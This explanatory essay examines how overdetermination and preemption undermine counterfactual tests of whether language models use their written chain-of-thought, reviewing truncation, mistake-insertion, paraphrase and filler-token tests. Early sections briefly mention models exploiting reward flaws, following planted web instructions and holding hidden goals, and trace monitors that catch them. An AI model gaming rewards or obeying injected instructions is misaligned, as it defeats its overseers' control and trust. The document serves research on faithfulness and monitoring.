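# Causal overdetermination and preemption in counterfactual tests of reasoning faithfulness

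## What it means for a written reasoning step to be used

Causal overdetermination occurs when two or more causes together produce an effect that each would have produced alone. Causal preemption occurs when one cause produces an effect and thereby prevents a backup cause from producing it. Both pose a problem for the natural idea that an effect would not have happened without its cause.

The same idea underlies experiments on large language models. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether a model uses that reasoning, researchers cut it short, add errors to it or reword it, and then check whether the answer changes. If a second cause was also producing the answer, or would have produced it once the reasoning was changed, the answer can stay the same even though the model used its written reasoning.

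### Reasoning traces and their readers

A model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text it writes between the question and its final answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical example. In the question, 30% of an invented people, the Huhulians, own at least one television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model must work out what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four. In its trace, the model restates the two figures, multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%, and picks choice D. A step is one unit of a trace, usually a sentence, and the traces in that study averaged four steps. Newer "reasoning models" learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards the model for good results. In its pure form, this training rewards the final answer regardless of what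 the trace contains.

People read traces hoping to learn what a model is doing and why. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for reading traces as a safety measure. A model that exploits a flaw in its reward function, or follows instructions planted in a web page, often writes this in its trace, in phrases as blunt as "Let's hack". An automated monitor can read the traces and flag or block suspicious actions. Traces have also given early evidence of models' hidden goals, and have exposed evaluations that went wrong because the model had memorised the material or the test software had a bug.

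All of this presumes some connection between the trace and what the model does next. Korbak and colleagues give two possible reasons for this connection. The first is necessity. In the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers and can return to the lower layers only through the written text, so a long enough series of intermediate results has to go through the trace. The second is propensity, meaning that a model may tend to write out its reasoning on easier tasks even when it could answer without doing so. In these cases it is hard to establish whether the written reasoning is used, because the model has another way to reach the answer.

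A trace can also look like a derivation of the answer without being one. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models on synthetic grade-school mathematics problems, for which a program can check every line of a trace. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. Other models, trained on traces from unrelated problems, never wrote a valid trace but still answered 82% of problems within the training range, mostly the short ones. Puduppully and colleagues note that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the network, and that their experiments do not measure whether a trace is a true record of the computation. Validity is also separate from use, since a model can use a wrong step and reach a wrong answer because of it.

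### Faithfulness

A true record is usually called "faithful". Lanham and colleagues use the definition from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), in which an explanation is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Jacovi and Goldberg were writing about explanations of language-processing systems before reasoning traces became common, and they mainly wanted to separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

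Reading a trace cannot settle whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could tell by looking would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore turn to experiments. An early kind, erasure, deletes the input words that an explanation marks as most important and checks whether the model's decision changes. Tests on reasoning traces do the same to text that the model itself wrote, and *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) still counts truncating and corrupting the trace among the behavioural tests of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Every explanation simplifies, so some input will always expose a gap between the explanation and the process, and a verdict of "unfaithful" based only on such a gap is easy to reach and uninformative.

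Use is narrower than faithfulness. A step is used if it took part in producing the answer on the actual run, whether or not the answer would have differed without it. A trace made up entirely of used steps can still be unfaithful, because it may leave out something else that influenced the answer, such as a hint in the question. A trace whose steps were not used is not necessarily unfaithful either. Lanham and colleagues allow that post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after its conclusion is settled, might correctly describe how the model got there, though they see no strong reason to expect it to. A test of use therefore rules out one important way a trace can mislead readers, but not others.

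### Dependence is enough for causation, but causation can do without it

The experiments test what the answer would have been if the trace had been different. The philosopher David Lewis based a theory of causation on questions of this form. In *Causation* (1973), he first defines causal dependence between two distinct events, c and e, that both happened. Event e depends causally on c if and only if e would not have happened had c not happened. Lawyers call this the but-for test. The answer depends counterfactually on a reasoning step if the answer would have been different without that step.

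A counterfactual claim is about a situation that never happened, so evaluating it requires a rule for deciding what that situation would have been like. Lewis's rule compares possible worlds by how closely they resemble the actual one. "Had c not happened, e would not have happened" is true when some world that lacks both c and e is closer to ours than any world that lacks c but still contains e. In practice, this usually means keeping the past unchanged until just before c, removing c with as small a change as possible, and letting events continue from there. A researcher does much the same when they keep the question and the early part of a trace, alter one step, and have the model continue.

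Lewis holds that dependence between actual events is sufficient for causation but not necessary, so one event can cause another that does not depend on it. He argues that causation is transitive, while dependence may not be. If d would not have happened without c, and e would not have happened without d, then c is a cause of e, even if e would have happened in some other way without c. Lewis therefore defines a cause as an event from which a chain of dependences leads to the effect.

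### Two rocks and two assassins

A few standard examples from philosophy show why this extra machinery is needed. The best known involves two expert rock-throwers, Suzy and Billy, and a bottle.

Suppose that both rocks hit the bottle at the same instant, each hard enough to shatter it alone. This is a case of overdetermination. If either Suzy or Billy had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle. Neither throw is therefore a cause under the but-for test, even though the bottle plainly did not break by itself. Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, discusses the same situation with two vandals and a window, and argues that each throw is a cause in its own right. Either throw would let an observer predict the breakage and would explain it afterwards, and a judge would hardly excuse one vandal because the other threw too. Some philosophers reply that only the two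 throws together are the cause. Lewis declined to use such cases to test his theory because he had no firm intuitions about them. The dispute matters less for reasoning steps, because a step only has to take part in producing the answer to count as used, and both rocks took part in the breaking on either view.

Preemption is asymmetric, and intuitions about it are much firmer than those about symmetric overdetermination. Lewis argued the point using letters for events; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates it with two assassins who take aim at a dictator. The first shoots and kills him, and the second, seeing her pull the trigger, holds his fire. If she had never taken aim, the second would have fired and the dictator would still have died. The death therefore does not depend on either assassin's taking aim, so the but-for test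 fails to distinguish the one who killed him from the one who did not.

Lewis's chain gives the right result here. The bullet would not be halfway to its target if the first assassin had not taken aim. By then the second assassin has stood down, so without the bullet the dictator would have lived. The death therefore depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on her taking aim. No such chain connects the second assassin to the death. Philosophers call this early preemption because the backup process stops before the main one has finished.

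*Two Concepts of Causation* (Hall, 2004) tells a version of the rock-throwing story in which the chain fails. Suzy throws a split second before Billy. Her rock shatters the bottle, and his then flies through the place where the bottle had stood. Her throw, not his, caused the shattering. But without her throw the bottle would have shattered a moment later, so again there is no dependence. This time no intermediate point helps, because if Suzy's rock were removed at any stage of its flight, Billy's would still be on its way. This is late preemption, in which the effect itself cuts the backup short by happening first.

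Hall argues that Suzy's throw can cause the bottle to shatter without affecting when or how it shatters. In an example he credits to the philosopher Stephen Yablo, Billy has a "Smart Rock" with sensors, an engine and instructions to break the bottle at exactly the time and in exactly the way that Suzy's rock does, should hers go even slightly astray. Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle, but her throw makes no difference to the time or manner of the shattering. This answers the objection that a shattering a moment later would be a different shattering, and that the actual one therefore depended on Suzy. The objection is not available for a test that records only which answer a model chose, because the test counts choice D as the same outcome however the model reached it.

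In all these cases, changing any one of the candidate causes leaves the outcome the same, as *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) says in general terms. Hall concludes that the word "cause" covers two relations, dependence and production. Dependence is the relation defined by the but-for test, while production is one event helping to generate another or bring it about. Suzy's throw produces the shattering, though the shattering does not depend on it. Dependence can also occur without production. In another of Hall's stories, Suzy is flying a bomber, and Billy, hundreds of miles away, shoots down an enemy fighter that would otherwise have intercepted her. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, though no physical process connects the two.

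A model used a written step if the step helped produce its answer. Counterfactual experiments measure whether the answer depends on the step, meaning whether it would change if the step were altered. Production and dependence usually occur together, which makes the experiments informative, but it is difficult to recognise the runs in which one occurs without the other.

### This answer, or answers of this kind

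Asking whether a written step helped to produce an answer in one run of a model is different from asking whether steps like it usually matter to answers like that one. The first question concerns a singular causal claim and the second a general one, and Lewis restricted his analysis to singular claims. An event can help cause an effect that events of its kind usually prevent. Heavy rain, for example, tends to put fires out, but Hall considers a forest that would have burned down in May if heavy April rain had not soaked it, and that caught fire from lightning in June. He thinks it at least plausible that the rain was among the causes of the June fire, since without it there would have been no forest left to burn.

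Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can yield a different trace each time. Lewis later extended his definition to cover chance. Under the extended definition, e depends on c if e would have been much less probable without c. The claim is still about a single run, though a researcher may need many repetitions to estimate the probability.

Most published figures describe tendencies across many traces. Lanham and colleagues collected 100 traces for each question and reported how often the answer changed for each task. The trace changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra word problems, and less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Such figures are useful for deciding whether to rely on trace monitoring for a whole class of tasks. They are less useful to an investigator who has one trace and one harmful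 action and must say whether a particular sentence led to it, because even on the science questions, some individual trace may have been decisive.

Averaging over many trials does not remove the problem of the second rock either, because it evens out chance variation but not a feature common to every trial. If Billy always throws just after Suzy, a thousand trials without her throw will all end with a broken bottle. An experimenter who looks only at the bottles will correctly report that her throws make no difference to whether they break, but would be wrong to add that her rock never broke one.

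Researchers make a similar inference when they interpret their results. Korbak and colleagues suggest that if altering traces seldom changes the output, the reasoning may be "more confabulated or performative". *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaced the whole trace with ellipses and found that no more than 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 model-dataset pairs. The paper infers that for most pairs the answer does not depend on the trace, and treats this as evidence that the model forms its answer before it writes any reasoning. The inference about dependence is sound, but the one about timing also assumes that the model did not work out the same answer by another route once the trace was gone. Similarly, a bottle that would have broken without Suzy's throw was not necessarily already broken when she threw.

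## Running the truncation, corruption and paraphrase tests

Most counterfactual tests now in use are based on four experiments that Lanham and colleagues ran in 2023 on a 175-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to be a helpful assistant. The model is weak by present standards, so its scores are a poor guide to current models, but researchers still use the procedures.

The experiments covered eight multiple-choice tasks. AQuA consists of algebra word problems, and LogiQA consists of logic questions from the Chinese civil service examination. ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA contain school science questions. MMLU draws on exams in 57 subjects, HellaSwag involves choosing the best continuation of a text, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. There were 100 traces per question, and after each one the researchers asked the model for "the single,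 most likely answer" and recorded the probability it gave each option. Most traces (89%) had three to six steps.

### Four ways to alter a trace

In the early answering test, Lanham and colleagues kept the question and the opening sentences of the trace, deleted the rest, and asked for the answer at once, so the model wrote no new reasoning. They did this at every sentence boundary, starting from an empty trace. In the Huhulian television problem, the model first answers with no trace, then after the sentence giving the 30%, then after the one giving the 24%, and so on. If it already picks D before any multiplication appears in the trace, the later sentences did not change its choice. Lanham and colleagues count that as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, and a changed answer as evidence that the model relies on the trace.

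In the adding-mistakes test, a separate model without the human-feedback training received the question and one sentence from the trace, and rewrote that sentence with an error in it. The researchers kept everything before that sentence, inserted the faulty version, and let the original model write the rest of the trace and then answer. In their example, the 24% becomes 20%. The model then calculates that 20% of 30% is 6%, finds no such option, and picks C, which is 4.67%. The answer has changed, so the model was not ignoring its trace.

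The same example shows that the chosen letter is a crude measure of a mistake's effect. Lanham and colleagues cite it as a case of a model choosing the nearest option when the answer it works out is missing, which they say happens often. But the 6% the model worked out is slightly closer to option D, 7.2%, than to the 4.67% it chose. If it had chosen the nearest option, it would have returned to D, and the researchers would have recorded no effect even though the mistake had carried through the whole calculation. They also judged at least 80% of the inserted mistakes plausible, so up to a fifth may not have tested much.

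The paraphrase test checks whether the exact wording of a trace carries information that helps the model but that human readers cannot see. A language model reworded the opening sentences without access to the question, and the original model then continued from the reworded opening and answered. The researchers reworded only the opening because the last sentences of a trace nearly always state the answer, and including them would give it to the model.

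In the paraphrase test, an unchanged answer counts in favour of faithfulness, because a good paraphrase keeps the content and a model that relies on that content should reach the same answer. After truncation or an inserted mistake, an unchanged answer counts against the model having used the reasoning. Pooling "answer changed" results across all the tests therefore mixes evidence for faithfulness with evidence against it.

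Lanham and colleagues found that accuracy after paraphrasing closely matched the original accuracy on almost all tasks. They also checked how often the model reached the same answer as before. For most tasks, this share rose smoothly as they paraphrased more of the trace, with slight exceptions for the six-sentence traces on AQuA and LogiQA. If the wording had carried a code, paraphrasing more of the trace should have destroyed more of the code, and the share should have stayed flat or fallen.

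The filler-token test replaces the whole trace with repeated ellipses. Extra text gives a model more computation before it answers, whatever the text says, and the model might use that computation for reasoning that it never writes down. The researchers tried filler lengths from zero up to the longest trace for the question, in steps of five tokens (the words or word fragments that a model processes). A gain in accuracy would have counted against faithfulness, but they found none, and accuracy fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA.

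That result does not carry over to stronger models, so ellipses are no longer a safe substitute for "no reasoning". In Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 answered 907 mostly easy competition mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 came between the problem and the answer. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found larger gains in the open-weight model DeepSeek V3. Filler raised its accuracy from 54% to 72% on questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations.

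| Test | Held fixed | Altered | Written anew by the model | Result that counts against faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Question and opening sentences | Later sentences deleted | Answer only | Same answer |
| Adding mistakes | Question and sentences before the mistake | One sentence | Later sentences and answer | Same answer |
| Paraphrasing | Question and meaning of the opening | Wording of the opening | Later sentences and answer | Lower accuracy |
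| Filler tokens | Question | Whole trace | Answer only | Higher accuracy than with no trace |

### The area over the curve

The results of truncating the trace at every sentence can be plotted as a curve, with the amount of the trace that remains on the horizontal axis and how often the model gives the same answer as it did with the complete trace on the vertical axis. If the model needs little of its trace, the curve is high from the start. Lanham and colleagues summarise the results by the area over the curve, which is the area between it and the 100% line. An area of zero means that truncation never changed the answer, and a larger area means more dependence on the trace.

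Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, approximate this area with a trapezoidal sum. Let mᵢ be the share of answers that match when i of the n sentences remain. Then

area = (1/n) × Σ ½[(1 − mᵢ₋₁) + (1 − mᵢ)], summed from i = 1 to n.

Suppose that four-sentence traces give matching answers 40%, 50%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the time as the sentences are restored one by one. The gaps below the 100% line are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the area is ¼ × (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 0.35. Under this rule the score cannot reach 1, because the complete trace always matches itself. Four-sentence traces would score 0.875 even if every cut changed the answer. Lanham and colleagues calculate the area separately for each trace length, then average the areas, weighted by each length's share of the traces. They score the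 inserted mistakes the same way.

| Task | Area, early answering | Area, adding mistakes | Accuracy without trace (%) | Accuracy with trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
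| ARC Easy | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

With few exceptions, the better the model does on a task without a trace, the lower its score. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on its reasoning when it cannot answer without it. On ARC Easy, the model is right 96% of the time with or without a trace, so there is little room for the answer to change. The score of 0.02 shows that answers on this task hardly ever depended on the trace, but the model may still have used it.

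The gain in accuracy from reasoning is a poor substitute for these scores. On LogiQA, reasoning adds only one percentage point, but the task has the second-highest area. The trace must have changed many answers there, about as often from right to wrong as from wrong to right. On HellaSwag, the trace lowers accuracy by almost five points, but the model still depends on it more than it does on several tasks where the trace raises accuracy.

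Truncation and corruption tests are not interchangeable, because one can show a large difference between two kinds of trace where the other shows almost none. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used both tests to compare ordinary traces with traces in which the model splits the question into subquestions and answers them in turn. With subquestions, the truncation score rose only from 10.8 to 11.7 on a scale of 0 to 100, but the share of answers changed by inserted mistakes rose from 9.6% to 28.7%.

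Lanham and colleagues meant each test to rule out one kind of failure. They warn against reading any of these scores as a direct measure of faithfulness, because post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful and reasoning that isn't post-hoc can be unfaithful. They had no independent way to see what the network was computing, so they could not check whether the tests were accurate or decide how much weight to give each one.

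To compare models of different sizes, they also used a shortcut, checking only whether a model gave the same answer with the full trace as with none. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion, and they concluded that larger models often produce less faithful reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the comparison on three families of openly available models and found similar trends under some conditions. They also noticed that weak models often gave the same letter twice because they favoured that letter. They corrected for this by dividing the unfaithfulness score by the rate at which a model repeats its letter after the options have been shuffled. Across models and tasks, the corrected score rose with accuracy (R² = 0.74, where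 1 would be a perfect linear fit). Bentham and colleagues doubt that a score so closely tied to accuracy can be used to learn much about faithfulness.

### Scoring probabilities instead of letters

An alteration can cut the probability of an answer from 99% to 60% and leave the chosen letter as it was. Many researchers therefore score the probability directly. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, do this in a study of how to train models to depend more on their traces. For a question q, a trace with steps r₁ to rₙ and an original answer a, their truncation score for step i is

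log p(a | q, r₁, …, rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁).

The first term is the log-probability of the answer given the whole trace, and the second is its log-probability given only the steps before step i. A score of zero means nothing from step i onward affected the probability. A score of 2 means the answer was e², or about 7.4, times as likely with those steps as without them. Because the cut removes step i and everything after it, the score measures the combined effect of all the deleted text. A high score for step 1 therefore shows that the trace as a whole mattered, but not whether its first sentence mattered on its own.

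Swaroop and colleagues compare two versions of each model, one trained only to give correct final answers and one trained with their method. The answer-only version of Qwen3-8B averaged 3.47 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and 0.15 on StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. These averages mean that truncation typically divided the probability of the original answer by about 32 on the mathematics problems and by less than 1.2 on the factual questions. This resembles the contrast between AQuA and ARC Easy. The version trained with their method scored higher, at 4.66 and 0.35, with comparable accuracy.

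Swaroop and colleagues also replace single steps with irrelevant facts from a related subject. In one version, the model rewrites everything after the replaced step, and in the other, the original later steps stay. They expect lower scores when the later steps stay, because those steps may already contain the result. But on SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic problems, the answer-only version of Mistral-7B scored 2.05 with the later steps kept and 1.04 with them rewritten, possibly because a model that rewrites the later steps can make up for the replaced one.

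In one example from Swaroop and colleagues, Qwen3-4B was asked whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a fast kind of dance music, at a funeral. It wrote four sentences of reasoning and answered correctly. Replacing any one of the four, with the rest rewritten, left the probability of the answer unchanged. Swaroop and colleagues take this as a sign that the answer was settled in advance. But the question itself states that funerals are sombre and raves are upbeat, so the model could find the same facts there however the trace was changed. They describe all their scores as proxies and warn that a model trained on them might appear more faithful than it is.

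### Corrupting a step and stopping there

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) combine corruption with truncation in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. To test step k, they keep the steps before it, put an error into step k, delete everything after it, and measure the model's confidence in the correct answer. For example, "She has 15 × 2 = 30 eggs" might become "She has 15 × 2 = 32 eggs". They discard altered steps that differ much in length from the original or that the model itself scores as too unnatural.

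Their measure uses logits, the raw scores that a network gives to possible next tokens before it converts them to probabilities. The margin is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any alternative. They define normalized logit difference decay, or NLDD, as

NLDD = 100 × (clean margin − corrupted margin) / |clean margin|.

They first divide both margins by a constant for each model, but the constant cancels, so the score is the percentage of the margin lost. At 50 the correct answer has lost half its lead, and at 100 it has lost all of it. A negative score means the lead grew after the damage.

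Ye and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 problems from each of three tasks. The average scores on GSM8K were 96.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, 96.1 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 61.5 for Gemma-2-9B. The models differed far more on PrOntoQA, where they had to make deductions about invented creatures ("Every wumpus is a zumpus"). Llama scored 20.6, DeepSeek 84.3 and Gemma −52.5, although Gemma answered 99% of the questions correctly. All three scored below 13 on Dyck-n, where they had to give the next closing bracket in a nested string.

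They call Gemma's behaviour on PrOntoQA "anti-faithful" and suggest that the trace distracts the model from an answer it has already computed. The negative score shows that Gemma did not need the intact trace to favour the right answer. But the procedure damages one step and removes all the later ones, and either change could have raised the margin.

The paper's main claim concerns a "reasoning horizon", defined as the step after the first at which damage does the most harm on average. Ye and colleagues place it at 70–85% of the way through a trace, and argue that the steps beyond it contribute little and could be cut. Their own table of horizons supports this less well than the summary suggests:

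| Task (steps) | Llama | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (8) | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Dyck-n (12) | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| PrOntoQA (16) | 16 | 16 | 11 |

The nine horizons range from 63% to 100% of the listed length, and only three fall between 70% and 85%. For Llama and DeepSeek on PrOntoQA, the horizon is the last step, so there are no later steps to cut.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score at step k can mean either that the model relied little on that step or that the earlier steps were already enough for the answer. Late steps always follow many intact steps, so scores could fall towards the end of a trace even if the model was using every step.

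### Same names, different tests

Researchers who say they use the 2023 tests often run simpler versions. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied all four to multiple-choice questions in eight languages, with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. For early answering, they kept only the first third of the trace, whereas *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) truncates one third of it. To add a mistake, Resck and colleagues had a helper model replace one word with its opposite and left the later sentences unchanged. Lanham and colleagues had the tested model rewrite those sentences, which let an error spread.

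On questions that mainly test knowledge, this small change noticeably lowered the probability of 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba, a language with far less training text. Resck and colleagues propose that a model depends on its reasoning when it cannot recall the answer. The evidence from Yoruba is more limited because the models produced a usable trace and answer for only 35% of the Yoruba questions.

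Their paraphrases changed 16% of answers, twice as many as their inserted mistakes did. They therefore treat paraphrasing as another form of corruption and count a changed answer as evidence of reliance on the trace, the reverse of the 2023 reading. They support this by reporting that the typical paraphrase differed substantially from the original in a character-by-character comparison. But a good paraphrase would also differ in this way, so the comparison cannot show whether the meaning changed. A researcher needs to check the meaning separately before deciding which reading applies.

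The filler test has been reversed in a similar way. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), by Zaman and Srivastava, replaces the trace with a single ellipsis and scores the trace as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. Lanham and colleagues (2023) instead looked for a rise in accuracy. If a model answers an easy science question correctly with its trace, with dots and with nothing at all, the 2023 test shows no sign of hidden computation, but the 2025 test gives the trace the lowest possible score.

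Human judgement offers an outside check, though people cannot observe the computation either. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) found that the standard score based on removing steps correlates negatively with human labels of faithfulness, so at the least the score and the labels measure different things.

Reasoning models write much longer traces, so the tests need further adaptation. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), the researchers stop the model after each step by inserting the marker that ends its thinking, add the opening words of an answer, and record the trial answer it gives. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five reasoning models wrote 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after a trial answer first matched the final one, and treats that first match as the point of commitment.

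However, a forced answer may not be one the model had settled on. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) followed 684 reasoning runs by two models. In about half of them, successive trial answers agreed within the first tenth of the trace, but across the runs these early agreed answers were correct 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the completed runs. When the researchers requested an answer from the same unfinished trace in two different wordings, the early answers varied with the wording. The request, as well as the reasoning, can therefore produce an early match or mismatch, and repeating the test with a second wording is an easy way to check for this.

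## How a backup makes a used step look unused

When damage to a step leaves the answer unchanged, researchers often conclude that the model had not used the step. The argument runs as follows:

1. If the model used a step, then damaging that step changes the answer.
2. Damaging this step did not change the answer.
3. Therefore, the model did not use this step.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the experiment supports the second one. But the first is false when the model has a backup, meaning anything that would produce the same answer without the step. The backup might be another step, text the model writes after the damage, or a calculation inside the network that never appears in the trace.

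Papers seldom state the first premise outright. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judging individual traces, counts a step as causally important if altering it changes the answer. This rule is sound, because dependence is enough for causation, but it does not cover steps that can be altered without changing the answer. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) do draw a conclusion about such steps in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, where they delete one sentence at a time from the traces of 16 models. In one example, a man with bladder cancer develops tinnitus after chemotherapy, and Claude Opus gives two steps of reasoning for answer D. The first traces the hearing damage to the drug cisplatin, and the second describes what cisplatin does to DNA. Basu and Chakraborty comment, "Decorative: remove either step, answer stays D." But both steps name cisplatin, so either could have pointed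 the model to D, just as either rock could have broken the bottle.

A defender of the argument could weaken the first premise to say that damaging a used step usually changes the answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis thought it relatively rare for an effect to have more than one sufficient cause. Assuming the same of reasoning traces is risky, because models often restate a result or check it by a second method, and researchers often test them on questions they can answer with no trace at all.

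The more common backups are, the more often a step that looks unused was actually used. Suppose a model used half the steps in a set of traces, and damaging an unused step never changes the answer. If one used step in ten has a backup, 9% of the steps that can be damaged without changing the answer were used. If eight in ten have one, the figure is 44%.

### Two ways to compute 17 × 6

Suppose a model must work out 17 × 6 and writes two steps before answering 102. Step A splits 17 into 10 and 7: 10 × 6 + 7 × 6 = 60 + 42 = 102. Step B treats 17 as 20 minus 3: 20 × 6 − 3 × 6 = 120 − 18 = 102. Assume for now that the model cannot do the multiplication without a written step, and that a damaged step stops supporting 102 without supporting any other number.

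Let A be 1 if step A is intact and 0 if it is damaged, and define B the same way for step B. Let Y be 1 if the model answers 102 and 0 if it does not. The symbols ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not".

In the parallel version, the model draws on both steps at once, and either would be enough:

Y = A ∨ B.

This is overdetermination. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) uses the same equation for a forest fire that lightning and a dropped match would each have started alone. He contrasts it with a fire that needs both, for which the but-for test correctly identifies each as a cause. The two products inside step A are like the second fire, because the model needs both 60 and 42 to reach 102 by that method. Without step B, an error in either product would show up in the answer.

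In the preemption version, the model consults step B only if step A fails. Let UA be 1 if the model uses step A, and UB be 1 if it uses step B:

UA = A

UB = B ∧ ¬UA

Y = UA ∨ UB.

These equations have the same form as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's equations for Suzy and Billy, in which Billy's rock hits the bottle only if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit. Here, using a step corresponds to a rock hitting the bottle.

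| Damaged | Parallel: answer | Parallel: steps used | Preemption: answer | Preemption: steps used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 102 | A and B | 102 | A |
| Step A | 102 | B | 102 | B |
| Step B | 102 | A | 102 | A |
| Both steps | Not 102 | Neither | Not 102 | Neither |

Damaging either step alone doesn't change the answer in either version, so the argument above implies that the model used neither step. In the parallel version, the model actually used both. In the preemption version, it used A but not B. Even there, the test gives no evidence that B was unused, because the result for B would have been the same if the model had used it.

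Damaging both steps shows that at least one of them can matter, but not which one the model used on the original run. Substituting the first two preemption equations into the third gives Y = A ∨ (B ∧ ¬A), which is equivalent to A ∨ B. The two versions therefore give the same answer for every combination of damaged steps, so an experiment that only damages steps and reads the answer cannot distinguish them.

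Halpern likewise points out that a causal model with only the two throws and the shattering treats Suzy and Billy alike, and has the same form as the model of the fire that either cause could have started. To distinguish Suzy from Billy, he adds variables for whose rock hits the bottle. An onlooker can see whose rock hits, but UA and UB describe what happens inside the network, and a reader cannot tell their values from the text.

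In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) say that a low score on a necessity test shows only that the model can do without the step while the other steps are intact. Their True-Thinking Score adds a second test for this reason. In a post about the work, Zhao and colleagues warn that a test of necessity alone may label a step "unfaithful" even though it contributes, for example by verifying an earlier result or solving the problem in another way.

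### A proposed limit on redundancy

Basu and Chakraborty also acknowledge that redundant steps would look decorative, but they argue that redundancy cannot explain the lowest scores. Their measure of necessity is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. Suppose a model has k independent routes to an answer, each sufficient alone. They reason that removing one step disrupts at most 1/k of the routes, so necessity should be at most 1/k. GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% when it classified reviews as positive or negative. They say redundancy could explain this only if the model had at least 1,000 separate routes, which is implausible.

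This argument has two errors. First, if necessity is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1 divided by the necessity. A score of 0.1% therefore allows any number of routes up to 1,000, including two. Basu and Chakraborty write the general inequality in this direction but reverse it when they apply it to GPT-5.4. Second, disrupting half of the routes need not change the answer half of the time. The 17 × 6 trace has two routes and a necessity of exactly zero, because the remaining route always yields 102. Their calculation would give infinitely many routes to this two-step trace and to Qwen3.5-122B, which had a necessity of 0.0% on the reviews.

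They also prove that, when a model always picks its most probable answer, their necessity score equals the average causal effect of the steps. But the proof defines a step's causal effect as the change caused by removing that step while keeping the others. The result therefore concerns dependence and doesn't establish whether the model used the steps.

Another of their findings fits redundancy well. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of grade-school mathematics problems with a trace and 2% without one, but removing a single step changed its answer only about 1% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call this "scaffolding" and conclude that the structure of the trace helps but the content of its steps does not. A trace that states most of its results more than once would produce the same pattern, because the model could still find a removed step's result elsewhere unless the whole trace was removed. Their data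 do not show which explanation is right. Under either one, the model needed the trace even though its individual steps scored near zero.

### How backups mislead each test

The standard tests alter different parts of a trace, so the backups that make a used step look unused differ from test to test. The table below applies each test to the 17 × 6 example. Its entries are deduced from how the tests are designed and are not measured error rates.

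| Test | Backup | Result | Usual reading | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace after A | Step A | Still 102 | B is post-hoc | The model used B together with A |
| Cut before A, then after A | Step A, once B is gone | 102 only when A is present | The model used A | The model used B and never consulted A |
| Add a mistake to A | Text written after the mistake | Still 102 | The model ignored A | The model used A, and repaired the damaged version |
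| Remove the whole trace | Latent route | Still 102 | The model ignored its trace | The model used A, B or both |
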